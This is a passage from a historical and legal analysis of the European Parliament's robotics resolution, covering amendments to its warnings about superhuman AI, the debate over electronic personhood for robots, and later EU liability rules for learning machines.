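Five amendments concerned the warning about superhuman AI. Three Liberals, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg of the Netherlands and Kaja Kallas of Estonia, wanted to delete the whole recital. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the prediction that AI might surpass human intellect within "a few decades" but deleted everything about control and survival. Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria kept the danger but wrote that it would arise "at some future point" if nobody monitored AI closely. Notis Marias of Greece suggested that AI might surpass human intellect only "to some degree".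 Delvaux herself replaced "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and kept the danger.

The final recital appears to combine Voss's cut with Delvaux's date. That would fit the committee's use of compromise amendments, which political groups negotiate to replace competing proposals. According to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a French bioethics news site, the committee adopted 64 of them. The committee passed the whole report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

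None of the five amendments came with a written reason. The members who proposed them may have thought the danger implausible, feared for the industry, or found the subject out of place in a civil law file. The Liberals' other amendments suggest that they preferred to address problems already under way rather than grand stories about the future, which is close to what Nordmann recommended. They tried to delete the draft's opening recital about Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem, and to replace Delvaux's sentence about humankind standing "on the threshold of an era" with one about the falling cost of producing goods and services. They also proposed a new recital on machine learning and the challenges it raised for non-discrimination, due process and transparency, which the committee adopted.

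That explanation is incomplete, because Schaake and van Miltenburg also replaced the recital on faulty code and on hackers taking over connected cars, drones and care robots, which were hardly science fiction in 2016. Their version called on developers to build in security from the start and accept liability, but no longer described what could go wrong. Several MEPs, including Delvaux, also cut the phrase "virtually unbounded prosperity", so the committee seems to have been toning down vivid language of every kind. It accepted Dzhambazki's recital on the long-term trend towards machines with the capacity "to think" after changing this to the capacity "to be trained". Marias tried and failed to have Hawking's objections to AI recorded. Two attempts to delete the reference to Frankenstein also failed, so the report that Parliament received still opened with his monster, though it contained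 no statement that an AI might turn on its maker.

The compromise on superhuman AI is also hard to defend. The Liberals' deletion was the consistent choice if members found the prediction too speculative for a legislature, but if they found it credible enough to keep, lawmakers needed to know the consequences. Delvaux's sentence was already cautious, with a "possibility", two uses of "could" and a "perhaps", and it said that preparation mattered. The final version says that AI may one day surpass human intelligence but gives readers no reason to act on that prospect.

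The clause on self-aware robots disappeared with less argument. Eleftherios Synadinos of Greece wanted to delete the whole recital, including its mention of Asimov's laws. Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Michał Boni of Poland, both from the centre-right, proposed removing self-awareness and adding that Asimov's laws should govern the way people give robots autonomy and the ability to learn. The committee mostly followed their proposal. It kept Asimov's laws, although Nevejans thought they had no legal meaning, and dropped self-awareness, which she thought was dangerous to treat so lightly.

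Her advice had little visible effect elsewhere. The committee kept the term "smart robot" and did not take up strict regulation of research on conscious or self-replicating machines. Delvaux had called for the creation of a European agency, which might have supervised such research, but the final text only asked the Commission to "consider" one. Members also removed the warning about superhuman AI, which the expert they commissioned had told them was worth repeating, so her study was not the reason for its removal.

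### Innovation, control and long-term research

The warnings against stifling innovation are easier to trace. Comodini Cachia, Boni and their Polish colleague Tadeusz Zwiefka supplied the recital asking for a definition of robots that does not hinder innovation. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian from Delvaux's own Socialist group, added that rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". Taken literally, that would exclude nearly any rule, including the safety checks required elsewhere in the report. Kallas added the phrase "so as to ensure that we do not stifle innovation" to a recital about cautious, step-by-step lawmaking. A similar phrase in another recital probably goes back to Dzhambazki, who asked Parliament to consider the effects of AI "without putting a full stop to innovation". Kallas also wrote the industry committee's opinion, which called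 for legal certainty "without stifling innovation". The committee approved the opinion by 54 votes to 1.

The legal affairs committee did not accept every call for delay. Comodini Cachia, Boni and Zwiefka wanted to record that researchers and innovators in robotics thought it might be too early for any liability rules. Kallas wanted Europe-wide regulation only "once technologies emerge and mature". Neither proposal made it into the report. Members agreed to be careful with a young industry, but most still wanted a law.

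In a new paragraph 3, the committee called it "essential" to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The preceding sentence, on developing robots that complement people instead of replacing them, came word for word from the industry committee. The civil liberties committee had asked for principles that would forbid robots to kill or harm humans and require them to obey humans and remain under their control. These were in effect Asimov's laws, though the committee did not name them. It adopted this request by 47 votes to none. The employment committee wanted design processes that ensured human control and made robots' actions reversible. In another new recital, Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, secured a call for human control and verification when companies or authorities use algorithms to decide about people.

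On paper, the demand for control "at all times" is stronger than anything in Delvaux's draft, because it has no date and no "if". It would apply to a superhuman AI as well as to a lawnmower. But the committee did not say who should guarantee control or how. Leaving aside the voluntary code and licences, the annex's detailed recommendations for the requested law do not include the demand either. Nevejans had looked at the question more closely. She agreed that people should always be able to make a robot obey, but added that it should first warn a user whose order was dangerous, in words suited to the user's age and understanding, and should refuse if the order put third parties at risk. Control "at all times" leaves no obvious room for such a refusal.

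The same paragraph also covered people's emotional attachment to robots, especially among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. The committee and its expert agreed on this subject. Nevejans proposed a principle against manipulation by machines that simulate feelings, and cited concerns that soldiers might risk their lives for a military robot they had grown fond of.

The European Parliament's committee report cut the warning from its recitals, which only give reasons, but added long-term risks to paragraph 7, which asked the Commission and governments to act. Delvaux had asked for short-term checks on "real risks". Paragraph 7 instead called for research into the dangers and benefits that AI and robots might bring in the long term, and for a public dialogue as soon as possible. The request for a dialogue came from the employment committee. The environment committee had argued,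 by 61 votes to none, that technology was developing exponentially while social systems could not respond as quickly, so assessment of long-term moral implications had to go hand in hand with development. Collingridge had the same worry about acting too late. Paragraph 7 did not, however, name loss of control as one of the risks to study.

The employment committee had also made a less dramatic case for worrying about control. Citing scientific studies, it listed four reasons why AI is hard to regulate: developers can work out of regulators' sight, teams may be scattered across countries, developers may combine existing components whose joint effects nobody understands until afterwards, and the finished system may be opaque. All four could be checked against conditions in 2016, so they would have met Nordmann's demand for present evidence much better than a forecast about the coming decades.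 The legal affairs committee left the list out of its own text.

### The horizon of 10 to 15 years

The time limit on the requested law stayed in the text at every stage. Nevejans approved of it, because a text written only for present robots would soon be obsolete. But she noted that a single discovery, such as a tiny, long-lasting power source that would let microscopic robots run by themselves, could open up prospects nobody had foreseen. Because lawmakers could allow only for foreseeable progress, she considered the promise of a later update important.

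The committee removed that promise. Instead, it asked for guidelines and codes of conduct alongside the law in paragraph 51, and in paragraph 19 it asked in general terms that EU law not fall behind technology. Removing the promise may have mattered more than the cut in the recital, because under Delvaux's draft the arrival of machines beyond the report's time horizon would have given the Commission a reason to act again. Without the clause, the horizon only marked the limit of what the report covered, and anything beyond it was left to "the long-term". The committee also deferred electronic personhood by adding the words "in the long run" to that option.

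Ten to 15 years from the 2017 resolution would be between 2027 and 2032. Neither the report nor the resolution explained why members had chosen that period or how the Commission should decide what was foreseeable within it. Politicians made the estimate, and the report did not require anyone to revisit it if AI advanced faster than they expected.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by a clear majority. Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, mentions human control at all times and the period of 10 to 15 years, but not the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect.

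## The dispute over electronic personhood for robots, 2016 to 2020

The European Parliament adopted its robotics resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. In paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to study six options when assessing the future law on liability. Five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The sixth, point (f), was to give robots their own legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most advanced could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with other people independently.

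Parliament asked for a study of electronic personhood for robots but did not recommend adopting it. This distinction was soon overlooked. Cuddy's Euronews report of April 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, described "plans to grant robots legal status".

### What Parliament asked for

Mady Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had gone further than the resolution. Its paragraph 31(f) gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and did not defer the status to a later date. The same paragraph would also have let a robot's compensation fund take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. Before the final vote, members removed these provisions and deferred the status. They also reversed Delvaux's proposal that the more a robot could learn or act on its own, the less responsibility other parties should bear. In the resolution, a robot's greater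 autonomy or ability to learn makes its trainer more responsible, and the European Parliament added in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage" a human must answer for the damage.

On the day of the committee vote in January 2017, Delvaux explained in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots* that robots could have a limited "e-personality", at least for compensation, similar to the status that lets a company sue or be sued. She added that this was "not for tomorrow", and that the law needed now was for robots already on the market or due in the next 10 to 15 years. In Robohub's *A European Perspective on Robot Law*, she said she had raised the idea because more and more robots would make their own decisions, and she wondered whether owners should still be liable for what those robots did.

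Paragraph 51 limited the requested law to questions foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, yet in paragraph 59 Parliament wanted the law's impact assessment to cover electronic personhood, a status meant for later. The annex to Delvaux's draft, which set out what the law should contain, had listed strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic personhood. The Commission could therefore ignore the idea and still give her nearly everything on that list.

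### Nevejans's argument

Nathalie Nevejans, the lawyer whom the legal affairs committee had commissioned to comment on the draft, called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". The proposed status had a practical purpose, to make somebody liable. Nevejans recognised that Delvaux had not based it on consciousness or feelings, which campaigners cite when they ask for legal personality for animals. She therefore had to show that it would not work or would do harm.

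She began with companies, which have legal personality by a legal fiction, whereas human beings have it by virtue of being human. A company can act only because people act for it, and without them, she wrote, it is "a mere empty shell". This describes company law fairly, and RoboLaw's researchers had made a similar point when they noted that someone would have to represent a robot in court. But robots could have representatives too, since lawmakers could require one for every registered robot.

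Nevejans replied that if a person stands behind the robot, the electronic person is only another fiction, and that it would be absurd to build such an elaborate mechanism for so little. This is the weakest part of her case, because people stand behind companies too, and companies are still useful. A company keeps its assets separate from its owners' assets, so creditors know what they can claim and shareholders know what they can lose. It is reasonable to ask whether anyone needs a similar separation for a care robot, but the presence of a human does not settle that question.

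Without a human acting on its behalf, a robot would have to perform legal acts itself. Nevejans asked how "a carcass devoid of consciousness" could do that. She thought it was impossible in 2016, would probably remain impossible for a long time, and was certainly not foreseeable within the 10 to 15 years that Delvaux had set.

Parliament already had in mind machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. Software can do these things without consciousness, and a court can hold whoever deployed it to the result, so a lack of consciousness does not prevent a machine from acting in law. Nevejans would have had a stronger argument by asking why the law should treat the machine as the contracting party when it can so easily give that role to the person who deployed it.

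Delvaux's draft had referred to "the attribution of rights and duties", so Nevejans asked which rights a robot would get, and whether they would include a right not to be destroyed, a right to dignity or a right to retire. She argued that nobody would buy a robot that could refuse to cross a dangerous area, demand leave from farm work, or require a salary before looking after an elderly person.

The idea of a robot salary had some basis in the draft, which mentioned payments to robots. But a company is a legal person and has no right to retire, and lawmakers can decide which rights go with a new status. They may not fully control this, though, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of legal persons as well as natural ones. A legal person created for one purpose can therefore acquire protections that its creators had not considered. The resolution omitted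 the wording that Nevejans objected to most, "specific rights and obligations".

Her best argument was that electronic personhood was meant to compensate victims, but a robot has no money unless somebody provides it. This objection applies however intelligent robots are. Compulsory insurance, perhaps with a fund behind it, would pay victims without creating a new kind of person, and the same paragraph already listed both as options. A defender of the status could answer that someone injured by a robot might face a producer, a programmer, an owner and a trainer, and would be better off with a single defendant. But another listed option met that need by giving each robot a registration number that led to its fund.

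Her charge that the idea came from novels and cinema may have been true of some supporters, but Andrea Bertolini of RoboLaw took it from company law, as did the green paper in its liability ladder. She also worried that recognising electronic persons would reduce human beings to the rank of machines and revive the old fear of artificial creatures, but she offered no evidence for either effect.

### The open letter of April 2018

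Early in 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, Nevejans warned that the communication could include legal personality for autonomous robots. Her warning appeared in a call for signatures published by SIDO (2018), a technology event in Lyon. She had written an open letter, modelled on one of Elon Musk's, to stop "this drift". She did not say how she knew what the Commission was considering.

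The reported number of signatures on the letter rose over time. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, reported 156 experts from 14 European countries on 11 April. Two days later, Hansens gave the figure as 162 in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, which printed the letter in full, reported 220. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog whose writer had decided to sign.

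The letter's signatories included the roboticist Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, and Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Computer scientists, law professors, chief executives and the digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis also signed. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* also lists health specialists and political leaders. The letter does not show what most roboticists thought, because nobody collected the names of those who disagreed.

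The signatories wanted European rules for robots, but they objected to the claim that autonomous, unpredictable, self-learning machines would make liability impossible to prove. They thought this claim rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of robots, a shallow understanding of unpredictability and learning in machines, and a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational press reports.

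They had some grounds for this complaint. Delcker observed that the best systems of the day excelled in one narrow field, such as playing Go or recognising images. Sharkey worried about Sophia, a humanoid robot that had received Saudi citizenship and a title from the United Nations. He said lawmakers believed such displays because they were not engineers. But Delvaux presented her draft in May 2016, two months after Sophia first appeared in public, so the robot's later fame cannot explain the clause.

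Opponents of electronic personhood could also be accused of being influenced by fiction. The book chapter *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* traces part of the reluctance to give machines legal personhood to the fear of losing control and of a "robot uprising".

The main dispute was about proof. Parliament had written that, where a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would not make it possible to identify who must pay. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard who had not signed the open letter, found the alarm puzzling. "Your cat makes autonomous decisions, too," she told Gizmodo, and nobody holds the cat legally responsible. The law can assign responsibility for an unpredictable animal, but it does so through a rule about animals and their keepers. For a robot that a manufacturer keeps updating and an owner keeps training, lawmakers would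 still have to decide who counts as the keeper. Nevejans had accepted in 2016 that damage might be hard to trace to a human error, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. She agreed with Parliament about the problem but opposed electronic personhood as the remedy.

The signatories then rejected three models for the status.

- **The natural person.** A robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention.
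- **The company.** A legal entity has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **The trust.** In this arrangement, known mainly from English law, a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories thought it too complex, and thought it would leave the question of liability unsolved. It would also still need a human trustee in the last resort.

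Delvaux compared electronic personhood to the status of a company. She had never proposed the natural person as a model, though a recital in her draft mentioned it as one of several categories into which robots might fall. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought the argument against that model was circular, since it amounted to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant that robots' rights might conflict with people's, the same is true of all rights.

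The signatories' objections to the company and trust models seem to conflict. They argued that a robot cannot be like a company because no human stands behind it, and that it should not have a trust because a human would have to stand behind it. These objections make sense only as the two halves of Nevejans's dilemma from 2016, and they have the same gap. The signatories wrote that a company has humans behind it and that this "is not the case for a robot", but they did not explain why a law could not require a robot's owner or maker to represent it, as company law requires a company to have directors.

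Delvaux answered on 13 April. According to Hansens, she said that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the implications. She also said that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them seemed to have contributed to it. She said she preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She told Delcker that she was not sure legal personality was a good idea and had mainly wanted a public debate. She was right that the resolution only asked for a study, but her account fits her own draft less well. The draft had proposed strict liability as the rule and called the question of a legal status for robots "more and more urgent".

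### Personhood without a mind

Defenders of the idea thought their critics had misunderstood the word "person". Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the existing model, in which the manufacturer or the owner is liable, would stop working once machines were fully autonomous. She argued that robots should then have some legal personality "like companies have", which would not mean that they were self-aware or could marry each other.

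Lucchetti's comparison has a long history. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV granted the status of a person to monasteries, and nearly every country now does the same for companies. Some legal systems have extended it to rivers and forests, although nobody supposes that a river or a monastery thinks. On this view, legal personhood is a set of separate powers and duties, and lawmakers can grant as many or as few of them as a purpose requires. *Legal Personhood for Models*, a forum post about later academic work on the subject, calls it a "bundle" for this reason. An electronic person would be a named, registered fund, and the robot's earnings could help to pay for its insurance.

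This defence answers the objections about consciousness, dignity and marriage, but not Nevejans's point about insurance, because a fund can have a registration number without being a legal person. Defenders would have to name something that legal personhood does and an insurance policy and a fund cannot do. One candidate is contracts, since a machine that buys and sells on its own account might need to own what it trades. But Parliament's clause was about compensation for damage, where the benefit of personhood is hardest to find.

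### The manufacturer's escape

Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility", and Nevejans told the same reporter that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey later repeated the point to Raconteur and added that it made no sense to hold a piece of code responsible for outputs it did not understand.

Suppose a delivery robot that is an electronic person with a €50,000 fund knocks down a cyclist whose care and lost earnings come to €400,000. If the robot alone is liable, the cyclist is €350,000 short and the manufacturer loses no more than it paid into the fund. If the manufacturer is liable for the rest, the cyclist is fully compensated, but electronic personhood adds little that an insurance policy would not. Parliament had insisted in paragraph 52 that the future law must not limit damages for personal injury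 merely because a machine had caused it. That would let the cyclist claim the full €400,000, but a robot that was solely liable could still pay only €50,000.

Darling thought electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong design incentives, because a company that does not pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Bertolini argued in 2014 that technical standards and reputation would keep products safe. That argument is weakest for the robots Parliament had in mind, because it is hard to write a standard for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

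Sharkey's remark is only partly fair as an accusation about motives. Some manufacturers did support the idea, and the green paper that first put it to the Commission came from an industry project. But Delvaux was a Socialist who wanted compulsory insurance and strict liability, and chief executives were among those who signed the letter against her. Limiting manufacturers' liability also did not depend on personhood. In point (c) of the same paragraph, Parliament had asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. Deleting point (f) would have left that option in place.

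### Machines that do not exist and rules that would not work

Opponents of electronic personhood made two different objections, often in the same paragraph. They argued that robots did not yet have the relevant abilities, and that the rule would be bad whatever robots could do.

The claim that Parliament overvalued robots belongs under the first heading, as does Nevejans's doubt that a machine could take part in legal life within 10 to 15 years. These objections were reasonable in 2018, but they weaken as machines improve. General-purpose models now converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, so critics can no longer dismiss the clause by saying that a machine has only one narrow skill. This progress has not made the clause a better idea. Manufacturers would still have an incentive to shift their losses, and victims would still need money that the robot does not have,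 which insurance would provide more simply.

Several outside experts who talked to Gizmodo accepted only the objection about timing. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought existing machines were almost certainly too simple to merit personhood, but that machines might merit it in principle. He wanted people to start debating the question but leave decisions for later, and pointed out that giving each robot a vote would be a serious matter because anyone can copy robots in large numbers. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere wanted to lay the legal groundwork early, and would presume a machine has the status of a person if it passes the same language and behaviour tests as a human. Hughes agreed with the signatories about current robots but thought they were wrong to rule out personhood for future ones.

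These three were discussing personhood that a machine deserves because of what it is, whereas Parliament's clause concerned personhood granted because people find it convenient. Consciousness in a robot would strengthen the case only for the first kind. Delvaux's critics could treat the two as one because her own text reserved the status for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots". If the aim was a fund for victims, there was no reason to limit the status to sophisticated robots, since a simple robot lawnmower can also injure someone.

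Experts dismissed electronic personhood as science fiction, but it was proposed as a remedy for a danger that few of them denied. Robots could cause damage that a victim cannot trace to anyone's mistake, and the Commission still had to find another way to compensate that victim.

### Autonomy reserved for humans

A month before the open letter became public, the EU's standing ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, published a statement that took a similar position, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018). The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was its rapporteur, according to Delft Design for Values' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it reserved the word for persons, who can make laws for themselves and choose which norms to follow. It concluded that no machine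 can have a person's moral standing or dignity.

This would rule out the natural person as a model for robots, but not the company, because a company is a legal person even though it has no human dignity. The group's definition of autonomy also conflicts less with the European Parliament's than it may seem to, because the two bodies used the word for different things and each had said so. Parliament's resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, and called this autonomy "purely technological". Nevejans approved of that phrase because it made clear that the autonomy did not come from consciousness.

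The ethics group was more original on responsibility. It asked whether humans might end up as moral "crumple zones", placed in a system just to absorb liability, like the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. For example, a safety operator who supervises twenty delivery robots at once might take the blame when one of them hits a child. The group feared that a powerless employee might carry the blame for a company, whereas Sharkey feared that a machine would. Insisting that a human is always responsible, as Parliament did in paragraph 56, prevents only the outcome that worried Sharkey. To protect the employee, lawmakers also have to specify which human is responsible.

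Frahm and Schiølin argue that the group's clean separation of humans from AI makes the technology look controllable and also gives the EU a task. If humans must stay in control in the name of European values, somebody has to guard those values, and the group assigned that role to the EU's institutions. It warned of uncoordinated national approaches and called on the Commission to find out whether existing legal instruments were enough or new ones were needed. In their view, ethics became a new justification for European integration, which had previously relied on markets and technical standards.

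Their evidence is a close reading of one short statement, so it shows what the text made possible but not much about what the members intended. The reading does help explain why the statement was useful to the Commission. Under the statement's definition, no machine can ever be autonomous, so new evidence cannot overturn the conclusion. A finding that current robots were too primitive for personhood would have needed regular review. The definition is convenient for an institution but gives lawmakers little guidance when the machines change.

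The Commission took up the statement at once. In a March 2018 notice carried by Wired-Gov, it announced a new expert group to draft ethics guidelines that would build on the statement. The group became the AI HLEG.

### How the idea dropped out

On 25 April 2018, two weeks after the letter became public, the Commission published its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which did not propose making robots legal persons. The letter may have helped keep the idea out, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Nevejans had said only that the communication "could" include the idea, Parliament had already deferred it, and the politician who introduced it was telling reporters that she might end up opposing it.

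Electronic personhood also faced legal objections. At the Utrecht seminar on 28 May, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person. According to RENFORCE Blog, he thought the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the single market might one day serve as a basis, but that an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to achieve. Speakers also doubted that anyone could define the robots concerned. Parliament's test was whether a robot takes decisions independently, and the blog's writer remarked that even the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions. A court would need a more precise test to decide which robots qualified.

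The Commission's expert group on liability, which reported in 2019, also saw no need for electronic personhood, and the status did not appear in any European law. The reasons for dropping it were mixed, and the strongest, that insurance would work better, did not depend on whether the technology was realistic.

Scholars have continued to debate the question. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, discusses the clause as part of a general theory of legal personhood. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, also starts from the clause and mentions the "small industry of think-pieces" that followed the letter. In *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), the law professor Federico Gustavo Pizzetti returns to the history of legal personality and maintains that the legal status of robots is still unsettled, even though the EU now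 regulates AI systems as products. The forum post on the "bundle" discusses Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, whose approach Diana Mocanu has since endorsed with some clarifications. The post concerns AI models, which have no body and may run as thousands of copies at once. Parliament had required "at least a minor physical support" before a machine counted as a smart robot, so the clause would not have covered these models even if the Commission had adopted it in 2018.

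## Who pays when a learning machine causes harm

In March 2018, a few weeks before the open letter against electronic persons became public, the Commission set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The part that dealt with AI had sixteen members, most of them legal scholars. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019, worked with technical experts on cases such as driverless cars, smart homes and drones, and compared how national laws would handle them. Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), came out on 21 November 2019, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

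The Commission asked whether existing liability law still gave investors stability and users confidence. The experts answered that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that a victim might have a good claim and be unable to prove it. If a smoke detector stays silent because of a bad wire, the fault may be easy to see. If the cause is a software error, the victim needs a specialist to examine the code. If the software has changed itself by learning, the specialist may find no clear answer. Some victims will not sue, because the analysis is expensive and they cannot predict whether they will win.

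The experts attributed the danger to properties that products already had in 2019, such as opaque software, updates after sale, dependence on outside data and vulnerability to hackers. It would therefore have passed Nordmann's test, which requires present conditions that could make a danger real.

### What the experts recommended

The experts recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for machines that endanger passers-by. European countries had already applied it to trains, cars and power lines. The experts did not think newness alone justified it. They had in mind vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, though they gave no figures. They left out smart home appliances, and doubted that strict liability suited surgical or factory robots, because patients can rely on their contract with the hospital and injured workers have their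 own compensation schemes.

The experts would hold the operator liable, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from running the machine. They preferred this word to "owner" because the owner of a driverless car may choose little more than the destination, while a company keeps updating its software and maps from a distance. Whichever of the two has more control would be liable. This is reasonable in principle, but an injured pedestrian cannot tell who controls the software, so the experts wanted lawmakers to specify in advance which operator would be liable. They answered the objection that strict liability discourages research by arguing that unsettled liability discourages it more, because a clear rule limits the risk and makes it easier to insure.

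Victims would normally still have to prove what caused their injury, but courts could lighten that burden, for instance when the machine had a known defect or only the company could interpret its data. A company that had broken a safety rule would have to prove that the breach did not cause the kind of damage the rule was meant to prevent. The experts rejected a presumption in favour of companies that followed the rules, because the technology changes faster than rulemakers can react. In 2014, RoboLaw's Andrea Bertolini had wanted to go further than a presumption and exempt producers who met technical standards.

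The experts also wanted producers to build in logs wherever logging would help explain an accident at a reasonable cost. If the logs were missing or the company withheld them, the court would presume that they would have supported the victim's claim. RoboLaw had similarly recommended a recorder for care robots. The experts exempted a talking doll, because its logs would include children's conversations.

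The experts thought compulsory insurance made sense for frequent or severe harm that operators could not afford to compensate on their own. But insurers without data on past claims might refuse to cover a new machine, and requiring insurance would then effectively ban it.

With these rules in place, the experts saw no need for electronic personhood. Like Nevejans, they pointed out that a machine can pay only with money somebody provides. They added that if the machine had too little money, victims would seek compensation from the people behind it anyway. They limited this finding to liability and current needs, and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

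Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticised the report partly for relying more on rules of evidence than on rules of substance. The criticism does not fit the proposal on operators, which would have changed what a victim has to prove. But the Commission never turned that proposal into a draft law, and the rules that did become law were largely rules of evidence.

### One accident under four sets of rules

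A supermarket buys small wheeled robots that carry groceries along the pavement and adjust their driving to what they encounter. After some months, one of them has learned to save time by passing close behind people who are standing still. A woman steps back from a shop window, the robot knocks her down, and she breaks her hip. Nobody programmed the robot to pass so close behind people, and it did not do so in the manufacturer's tests.

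Under the 1985 product liability directive, a bystander hit by a supermarket's robot would sue the manufacturer and have to prove her injury, a defect in the robot and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, and a robot that runs into bystanders seems to qualify. But the experts thought it uncertain whether an unpredictable decision by a learning machine counts as a defect. The robot's condition when the manufacturer first put it on the market is also decisive, and this robot only later learned the manoeuvre that injured her. In most member states, the manufacturer could also use the development risk defence, an exemption for undiscoverable defects that had worried the RoboLaw researchers. Her claim against the supermarket would depend on national law. In France, the keeper of a thing is liable for the damage it does, but elsewhere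 she might have to prove carelessness.

If the robot were an electronic person, the injured woman would sue the robot itself. Parliament never worked out the procedure, but its wording suggests that she would only have to prove that the robot had caused her injury. She would probably win, but she could collect no more than the robot's fund contained. To recover the rest, she would have to sue a person or company and prove her case under the ordinary rules.

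Under the 2019 recommendations, a person injured by a supermarket's robot could sue the supermarket as the operator, and would have to prove only that the robot caused the injury while it was running. The manufacturer might be the liable operator instead if it ran the robots from its own servers and controlled what they learned.

The experts used the example of a delivery robot to explain what should happen when the cause of an accident is unclear. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may also have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen from a nearby building. If the causes on the retailer's side are together much more likely than the others, the retailer would have to prove that none of them led to the accident.

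The woman could also sue the manufacturer for a defect. If the manufacturer still controlled the robot's updates, it could not object that the defect appeared after the sale. It could not use the development risk defence either. The experts wanted to exclude that defence wherever a producer could predict that something unforeseen might happen, as anyone who sells a machine that learns can.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 moved it by a day. Under the new directive, the woman would again sue the manufacturer and again have to prove injury, defect and causal link, but she would have more help:

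- Software counts as a product, and the court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.
- Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Driving into a bystander could well be such a malfunction.
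- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It is also liable for software defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, or, if neither exists, the company that stored and dispatched the robot.

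The manufacturer generally keeps the development risk defence, and courts will have to decide whether it covers an unexpected manoeuvre by a machine built to learn. The supermarket is liable under the directive only in special cases, such as when it built or substantially modified the robot.

### The AI Liability Directive

If the supermarket had ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, the woman might have a better claim against it for carelessness, which product liability does not cover. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help with such claims under national law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* explains that courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, on certain conditions,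 presumed causation. The woman would still have had to show that the supermarket was at fault, so a careful supermarket would have owed her nothing. The proposal offered victims less than the experts had recommended.

The legal affairs committee gave the file to Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting the warning about losing control of superhuman AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, members suspended work on the file until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent a version adapted to that act in July 2024. In January 2025, Voss argued that combining 27 national liability laws made sense, but he would consider dropping the text if it added no value, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

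On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach. The announcement followed a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

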